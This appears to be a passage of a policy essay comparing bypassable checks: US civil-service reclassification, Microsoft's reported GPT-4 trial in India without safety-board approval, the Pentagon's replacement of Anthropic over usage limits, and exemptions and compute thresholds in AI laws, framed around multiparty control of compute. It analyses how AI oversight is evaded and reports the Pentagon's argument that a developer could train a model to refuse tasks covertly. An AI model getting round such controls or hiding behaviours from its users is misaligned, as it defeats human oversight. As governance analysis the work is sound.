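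The new rules would let a superior replace Marsh just as quickly if she were bad at her job. Under the old rules, a superior who wanted to replace her for missing deadlines would have had to document the failures, usually give her time to improve, and defend the decision on appeal. Some managers would have moved her to another office to avoid this process.

### The same exception, applied to more people

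The board's members kept their powers over every case that still reached them, and Congress changed neither the right of appeal nor the exception. The president placed more people under the exception. This was a reclassification, even though the result for Marsh is the same as if Congress had exempted her job by name.

Franco's government needed a new law in 1947 to classify more crimes as terrorism and send them to military courts. Trump could rely on an existing law, which lets the president determine which of the jobs he has placed in a special schedule have a policy-making character. The president therefore decides which employees may appeal to a board that exists partly to restrain the executive. A law on compute keyholders would have a similar weakness if it exempted "routine" workloads and let developers decide which of their own workloads were routine.

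The main legal dispute is whether the exception can be applied so widely. OPM argues that the text describes the character of a job and does not mention political appointees, and that committee reports are not law. Bednar answers that several other statutes define a "political appointee" as someone whose job has exactly this character, which suggests that Congress thought the two were the same. OPM replies that each of those definitions applies only within its own statute.

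OPM's reading is plausible for a career official who runs a policy office, but much less so for someone who only handles draft regulations. Bednar accepts that the president could lawfully create some version of the schedule. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so judges must now decide such questions themselves. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain how that ruling applies to a president's interpretation.

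### Accountability, performance and loyalty

The administration's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters elect a president, who must delegate to career staff because he cannot personally supervise the many decisions Congress has assigned to the executive. If those employees obstruct policies they dislike and the president cannot remove them, voters cannot hold anyone responsible. OPM adds that this idea is old. In 1963 a federal appeals court allowed an agency to remove an employee from a policy-making job only because his superiors did not think him suited to advancing their policies.

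OPM also argues that agencies find it too hard to dismiss employees. In the board's own survey, only 41 per cent of supervisors were confident that they could remove an employee for serious misconduct, and 26 per cent for poor performance. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, outside investigators found in 2024 that managers had moved employees accused of sexual misconduct to other posts, partly for fear of being sued.

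Many supervisors in the survey expect to fail, which may discourage them from trying, but the survey does not show how often they would fail. Investigators at the FDIC identified ten root causes, and fear of litigation was only part of the explanation. Much of OPM's evidence also concerns the federal workforce in general, but the new schedule covers a small group of mostly senior people.

Delay is a more persuasive complaint. One commenter pointed out that the board's administrative judges took an average of 130 days to decide a case in the 2024 financial year. OPM replied that this figure leaves out review by the board's members, which takes much longer, especially when the board has too few members to act. It had too few for about eight months in 2025, after Trump removed one member and another retired. The president and the Senate could shorten such delays by filling vacancies, without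 taking away anyone's right to appeal.

Critics fear that officials will use the schedule to demand political loyalty. Ron Sanders, who chaired an advisory council on federal pay in Trump's first administration, resigned over the 2020 order and called it "a smokescreen". The current version forbids dismissals for political affiliation and does not require employees to support the president personally, but they must "faithfully implement administration policies", and their own agency judges whether they have. Bednar considers the promise of political neutrality meaningless if employees cannot challenge a dismissal that breaks it.

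Most of the critics' evidence concerns what officials could do under the rule, not what they have done. But the Office of Management and Budget's attempt to include administrative assistants in 2020 suggests that at least one agency was willing to stretch the category. OPM had also been asking applicants for many federal jobs to write about how they would advance one of Trump's executive orders. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the question as a likely violation of free speech, according to the American Federation of Government Employees, a union that brought the case. The question did not affect people already in the civil service, but it is some evidence for the critics' concern about loyalty.

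### The lawsuits

Unions and advocacy groups began suing as soon as Trump revived the schedule. In one of the first cases, the government argued that the challenge was premature because it might never apply the policy to the people suing. Judges in Washington and Maryland put the early cases on hold until OPM had finished its rule. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Rule Over Federal Worker Firings Exhumes Lawsuits* (2026) reported that the challengers promised to return to court the day OPM released the rule.

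The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, and an association of federal employees and retirees filed a new complaint in Washington three weeks after the president published his list. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), written by lawyers for the two groups, argues that Congress created the exception for political appointees and that the president cannot use it to strip career staff of their protections. The groups also argue that the right to keep a job is a form of property, so the government may not take it away without a fair procedure.

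In August 2026 the government asked the judge to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. The groups responded in October with statements from seven affected employees who asked to remain anonymous, which the government opposed. People whom an agency can dismiss without explanation have reason not to give evidence against it under their own names. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*.

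The Maryland case has moved even more slowly. In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government environmental staff, joined AFGE and other unions in asking to file an updated complaint. By mid-October, more than four months after the 8,000 employees lost their appeal rights, the court's docket showed no decision on that request. A third challenger, the National Treasury Employees Union, had permission to update its own complaint once the president listed the jobs.

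The administration has also dismissed some career employees without reclassifying them first, arguing that Article II of the Constitution gives the president that power whatever the 1978 Act requires. *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (Wagner, 2026) reports that Judge Jesse Furman in New York rejected this argument in October 2026, saying it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". If a higher court accepted the argument, the president would have little need for Schedule Policy/Career.

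Another OPM rule moves some appeals from the board to OPM itself. Under the rule, OPM can declare current employees unsuitable for government work, order their agencies to remove them, and hear their appeals. AFGE and three other unions sued in California in August 2026, and the case was still at an early stage that autumn.

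## Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Pentagon: AI decisions taken without the gatekeeper

According to later testimony, Microsoft tested a chatbot on people in India in late 2022 before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the underlying model. In 2026 the Pentagon replaced the AI company Anthropic with other suppliers after Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its models. The safety board and Anthropic had a say only through private agreements, unlike the courts and boards in the earlier cases, whose powers came from a constitution or a statute. Microsoft and the Pentagon could therefore proceed without them and without changing the law.

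### A board belonging to the companies it reviewed

OpenAI develops the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft, its main investor, supplied the computing power and built the models into products such as the Bing search engine. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. Reviewers would then try to find out what the model could do and whether it was safe. Microsoft says the procedures began in 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models that went through them.

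The board was a joint body and seems to have drawn its members from the two companies, so it lacked the independence of a court. It also relied on people to follow the procedure. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models and owned the computers that ran them, and apparently nothing on those computers checked for the board's approval.

### The test in India

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported in February 2023 that Microsoft had publicly tested a chatbot called "Sidney" the previous November. The chatbot already had some of the problems that embarrassed the company when it announced Bing Chat. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had drawn attention to the evidence. The evidence indicated that a test had taken place, but not which model Microsoft had used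 or whether the safety board had approved the test.

The claim that Microsoft had skipped the board became public in June 2024, when the New York Times interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it found out. A Microsoft spokesman at first said that the test had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

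Later accounts contradict that response. In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 without approval from its joint board with OpenAI. OpenAI's directors, who sat on a separate nonprofit board overseeing the whole company, learned this from an employee after one of their meetings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been at the meeting but had not told them, as *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* also recounts. A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 added that OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

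Sworn testimony followed that spring in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how his lawyers attacked Altman's credibility. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

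Campbell's testimony, Hagey's reporting and The New Yorker's investigation all support Kokotajlo's claim, although some of these accounts may come from the same people's memories. The safety board's records would be better evidence, but they do not appear to be public.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need approval?

In November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper, updated version of GPT-4. Hagey reported that Altman had told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department did not think the model had to go through the safety board. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea. Tasha McCauley, then a director, also said in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that Altman had wrongly claimed the lawyers' support.

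Musk's lawyer made the same allegation at the trial. Piedmont Exedra reports that he asked an expert on nonprofit organisations to assume it was true, and the expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct. The expert's answer is an opinion about how directors should behave, not evidence of what Altman said. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI had a better approach to safety than Musk's company, which may well be true but does not answer the complaint about the safety board.

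Even if Altman was wrong about the lawyers, he could have been right that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review. Under the procedure Microsoft described, whether a model needed review depended on its capabilities, and a new version of a model the board had already examined might not have reached the level that triggered another review. Similarly, someone might have argued that the limited trial in India was not yet a release. In both cases the companies could avoid a review by reclassifying what they were about to do. Reclassifying took even less effort than the president's list of policy-making jobs, because the companies did not have to publish anything.

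The nonprofit directors could have acted as a second check only if they knew which reviews had taken place. Hagey reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

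The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian test among the red flags that led to his dismissal. Microsoft quickly offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. The directors had the legal right to choose OpenAI's chief executive, but that right gave them little control once the staff could do the same work for Microsoft.

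### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed the military to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. AI laws commonly exempt national security, so a supplier's terms can be one of the few outside limits on how the military uses AI.

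These terms were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when writing existing laws, and that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that operate without human control. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over it.

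Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

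Hegseth's main objection was that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces may do. This is a serious point, because the public can neither elect nor remove Anthropic's managers. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. By this account, Anthropic was declining to sell a product for two purposes, as companies often do.

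Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have given Anthropic a say in particular operations. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the limits in its usage policy.

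### Other suppliers, other terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added further wording on surveillance on 2 March after public criticism.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A list of prohibited uses, shorter than for ordinary customers | "All lawful purposes" |
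| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Technical control | None after the Pentagon installed the model | OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers, with filters that it can update |

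OpenAI considers its agreement stronger than Anthropic's because it can check for forbidden uses itself. It also says autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon rather than in the cloud. These are advantages over a promise that the supplier cannot verify. But the contract's limit on weapons depends partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The Decoder also argued that "all lawful" use leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

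OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it identifies by date. The text is less clear about surveillance. Among other authorities, it cites Executive Order 12333 without specifying a version, and the president can amend that order without Congress.

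OpenAI also said that the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the Pentagon was refusing to promise Anthropic that it would not do something it had no plans to do, and they disagreed about who could set the limit.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company. Senator Warren complained in her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about safeguards in the contracts. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether any of the new suppliers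 had obtained limits like Anthropic's.

The military's move away from Claude took months. In March it was still using the model, mainly through Maven, a system supplied by the contractor Palantir, and had relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September, and that he expected to finish the rest that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

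Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. Buying from several suppliers is ordinary good practice, but it also means that no single company's refusal will matter much in future.

### The argument that a supplier is itself a risk

Besides changing suppliers, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March. It did so under two laws, from 2010 and 2018, that let the government exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

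The government argued that a company with strong views about how the military should use its model might build those views into the model. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

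Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not reach or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then shifted its argument to updates, since Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could train one to refuse certain tasks without telling anyone. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer spoke at a hearing in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

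In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage" a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version of Claude before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, but she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

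The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both sides of the decision. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that Anthropic shaped Claude's behaviour through training, even if it had no switch to turn the model off, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

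Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appeared in the same definition as words such as "sabotage", she thought it required deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

The government's best argument is the one about updates, but it applies to every company that trains models. A buyer of rifles can inspect them and keep them for decades, whereas a buyer of AI models depends on the developer for each improvement, and tests may miss a behaviour that the developer has hidden. OpenAI can change its filters while the Pentagon is using the system, which gives it more immediate influence than Anthropic had. The main difference was that Anthropic had refused a term and the others had signed. A company that wanted to sabotage its customer would have little reason to announce its objections first.

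The majority's reading could also cause problems for multiparty control. A keyholder who withholds a signature denies a chip's function, however good the reasons. A defence secretary might therefore be able to exclude locked chips from military systems as a supply-chain risk and buy unlocked ones. The court did not consider this, and Congress could prevent it by writing an exception into a law on keyholders.

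Both rulings may change. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios reported that the government was likely to appeal in the California case (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Even if Anthropic won both cases, the Pentagon could still buy from its competitors.

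### One willing supplier is enough

Microsoft had no other board to ask for approval, but it could skip the Deployment Safety Board because the companies that founded the board also controlled the models and the computers. A lock that required the board's signature might have stopped the test in India, but only if the rules counted a limited trial as a workload needing approval and Microsoft could not remove the lock from its own machines.

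Anthropic was in a different position, because the Pentagon could not get new versions of Claude without its cooperation unless it compelled the company by law. But Anthropic's refusal could constrain the Pentagon only until another supplier agreed to provide what Anthropic would not, and the Pentagon turned to another supplier. Such substitution resembles a transfer of jurisdiction, since the decision passes to a more agreeable party, but it needs no legislature. Anthropic lost its influence over what the Pentagon did with AI, even though it kept all its rights over its own models.

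The effect of a refusal therefore depends on how many approvals the buyer needs. Suppose eight suppliers each have an even chance of refusing a request, and decide independently. A buyer who needs only one of them will fail only if all eight refuse, which has a probability of 1 in 256. If the same eight were keyholders and all of them had to sign, a single refusal would block the buyer, and the probability of failure would be 255 in 256. If only five of the eight had to sign, the buyer would fail about 64 per cent of the time.

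Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Suppliers watch what happens to one another, so the penalty may make the next refusal less likely. A government that could impose similar penalties on keyholders could put the same pressure on them.

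## AI laws, 2023–2026: what exemptions and compute thresholds leave out

No law yet requires keyholders to approve an AI workload. A legislature writing such a law would have to define which compute the law covers, and existing AI laws show how it might do that. Most exempt at least some national-security activity. Most also apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and they rely on developers to calculate how much they used.

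The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. In the United States, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act followed later that year, and Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals before Congress: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts.

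The laws in force mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose information. The MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Keyholders would intervene even earlier, before training begins. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected governments to introduce oversight of training gradually. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs, and might eventually need its approval, as they do for rocket launches.

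### Military purposes in the European Union

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries and intelligence services. It depends on the system's purpose, so nobody has to grant it, and the people who run the system are usually the first to decide what that purpose is.

This gap is deliberate. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble says international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The wording on contractors may be a response to 2020 rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice applied privacy law to governments that made telephone companies keep or hand over data for security purposes.

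The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must meet the Act's requirements, although the army's own use remains exempt. The exclusion refers to AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them, so a commercial model remains subject to the Act when a defence ministry buys it. A ministry that trained a model for itself and never put it on the market would probably have no obligations under the Act.

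Under the EU AI Act, police must meet strict conditions before using live facial recognition to find someone in a crowd, but an intelligence service could use the same cameras for national security without meeting any of them. Both kinds of agency investigate terrorism, so a government might be able to avoid the conditions by putting an intelligence service in charge. The Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but someone would have to find out about the system and bring a case to rely on that ruling.

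### Research and internal use

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, though it does cover tests in real-world conditions. Another clause excludes anything developed solely for scientific research. Legislators included both exclusions because they did not want to regulate experiments that might never lead to a product.

For the largest models, the first exclusion is narrower than it looks. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. The Commission's 2025 guidance also treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run, so the provider must manage the model's risks from then on.

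These duties concern models that a provider intends to put on the market. According to the Act's preamble, a model used purely for a company's internal work does not count as on the market if that work is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company could have a powerful model do its own research with little supervision under the Act. This gap is probably a side effect of writing the rules as product regulation, where the danger normally begins with a sale.

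American legislators have paid more attention to internal use. California requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment.

Several parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, also cover internal use. But the Act's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. If a law on keyholders used a similar definition, it could be unclear whether a trial like Microsoft's in India needed approval.

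### Lawful government activity in the United States

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about their largest models and computing clusters. Separate guidance issued in 2024 set minimum safeguards for federal agencies' use of AI systems that affected people's safety or rights. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard by giving written reasons. A presidential memorandum set separate rules for national-security systems. All of these rules depended on the president, and Trump ended the companies' reporting duties by revoking the order.

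California took a different approach in SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, which a state has little power to regulate anyway. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This protects the developer from having to break either the law or the contract, but it also lets an agency and a company set aside part of a state law by contract.

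The July version of the FRONTIER Act copies the exclusion for "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The clause matters more in a federal law, because Congress can regulate federal agencies. It excludes risks from that lawful activity but doesn't exempt any organisation, so a company that sells to the Pentagon would still have to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The largest companies would also have to pay an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risks.

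However, a danger arising from the government's lawful use of a model would not count as a catastrophic risk, so the verifiers would have no duty to assess it. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but not on this ground. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes these emergency orders as the only way any federal actor could restrict a model because of a catastrophic risk. The scope of the exemption would depend on the meaning of "lawful", which the government's own lawyers would usually interpret first. The same word was at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

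| Law or proposal | The government's own activity | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excluded if purely for military, defence or national-security purposes; other public bodies are covered | No permission needed; the purpose decides |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Separate rules for civilian agencies and national-security systems | An agency's chief AI officer could waive safeguards |
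| California's SB 53 | Risks from lawful federal activity do not count | A federal agency, in effect, through a conflicting contract |
| New York's RAISE Act | Definitions close to California's, after amendments | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Risks from lawful federal activity do not count | Nobody for a single project, but an official could raise the thresholds |
| MONITOR Act | Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption | The new regulator would decide on each release |
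| SAFE AI Act | Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption | The commerce secretary would decide whether to block a release |

Even without an exemption, the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would be a weak check on the government itself. Both would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss. A commerce secretary would be in a difficult position if the president wanted a model that the evaluators considered unsafe. Multiparty control could address this problem only if some keyholders did not answer to the president.

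Congress could also take decisions away from the states. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. In its summary, Representative Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill targeted. State regulators would have stayed in office with less to regulate. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

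### Where the thresholds are and who can move them

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Lawmakers usually express it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Executive Order 14110 set one ten times as high, at 10²⁶, and California, New York and the FRONTIER Act use the same figure. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but well below the American ones.

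In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In California, every developer above the threshold has some duties, but only those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must have a safety framework. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft would have put a $50 million revenue test into the basic definition, so a developer earning less would have had no duties.

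The American definitions count the original training run and later training by the developer, including fine-tuning (further training on more specific material) and reinforcement learning (training through rewards for good results). The EU counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including computation used to generate artificial training data.

Developers calculate their own training compute. The European Commission's guidance lets them estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and its training data, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. The Commission can demand information and fine a provider that gives false answers. But Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to verify the figures.

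Cloud companies already have better evidence in their records of how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which Ansari considers usable for monitoring today. Nvidia's H100 chip also has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Keyholders would need a reliable figure more urgently than today's regulators do, because keyholders would have to decide before the computation ran.

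The power to change the threshold matters because the compute used in the largest training runs grows quickly. Ansari cites an estimate that it has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about twenty months, so a threshold that only the largest model reaches will soon apply to many more models.

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to raise or lower the compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, but it sets no formula for these changes. One group of researchers has recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. In California, a state department will recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

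Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. Yet the bill also directs the official to set thresholds that cover every model and developer whose activities present a catastrophic risk, accounting for more efficient algorithms and hardware. If efficiency gains made models below the thresholds dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to them. Raising the thresholds would release models from the law without a finding about any particular model, much as the president's list put more civil servants under an old exception.

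The drafters probably chose the upward-only rule to assure smaller companies that an official would not unexpectedly bring them under the law. The conflict with the bill's own criteria looks more like an oversight.

### Contesting a classification

An EU provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. It must present its evidence when it notifies the Commission, and the duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as its test performance and number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

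The EU threshold is therefore only a starting point, since officials can exempt a model above it or include one below it. This makes the rule less likely to become outdated, but a decision about one company's model may depend on how well the company argues or how much political support it has.

California has no comparable procedure. Its threshold is fixed at 10²⁶ operations, and a developer that disputed the state's count would probably make its case in court after the attorney general had sued. The July FRONTIER Act also uses a fixed threshold for coverage, but it lets a developer contest an emergency order, first at a hearing where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order and then in a federal court in Washington. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Under multiparty control, the developer would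 instead have to wait for approval, so it would be the one harmed by any delay.

Some classifications don't depend on compute. The July bill would require a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified model. Adding a feature or releasing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) could count as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would write the criteria, but each large developer would describe in its own framework how it decided whether a change met them. The developer would therefore judge first, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4 Turbo.

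### One modified model under different counting rules

Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases the result. Whether the second company has any duties as a developer depends on which compute the law counts.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Status of the second company |
|---|---|---|
| All training so far (California and the July FRONTIER Act) | 9 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above 10²⁶ | Developer of a frontier model |
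| New training as a share of the original (the EU's 2025 guidance) | 2 ÷ 9 = 22 per cent, which is less than one-third | Not treated as the provider of a new model |
| New training only, with a threshold of 10²⁶ (an invented rule) | 2 × 10²⁵, which is below 10²⁶ | No duties |

The first company's model is above the EU threshold, so that company keeps its European duties whatever the second company does. In California, the first company's model is not a frontier model, because 9 × 10²⁵ is below the 10²⁶ threshold, so duties begin with the second company.

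The European rule is sometimes stricter than the American one. If the original training had taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second company's modification half as much, the EU guidance would treat that company as the provider of a new model with systemic risk, but the total of 3 × 10²⁵ would be far below the American threshold.

Thousands of businesses adapt other companies' models, and the Commission chose its one-third rule to regulate only those whose changes were large enough that they were likely to alter a model's abilities or risks significantly. It acknowledged that few modifications were that large in 2025. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the guidance isn't binding on courts.

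The rule measures the compute used to modify a model, not how much the model's behavior changes. A fairly short round of training can change how a model behaves, for better or worse, with far less than a third of the original compute. California's approach of adding all the compute together has the opposite weakness, because a company could become a frontier developer by making a trivial change to a model just below the threshold.

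### Computation after training

Training compute was a fairly good guide to what a model could do when developers improved models mainly by training larger ones on more data. Belfield assumed this trend would continue, and accepted that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if, for example, algorithms improved significantly. In September 2024, the month he published the paper, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

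Models of this kind use more computation while they are working. They can try several approaches to a problem, check the results and start again, and they often do better with more time. None of that computation counts toward the training total. If one company licensed a model to answer short questions and another licensed the same model and ran a thousand copies on a research problem for a week, the model's legal status would be the same in both cases, although the second company could achieve much more with it.

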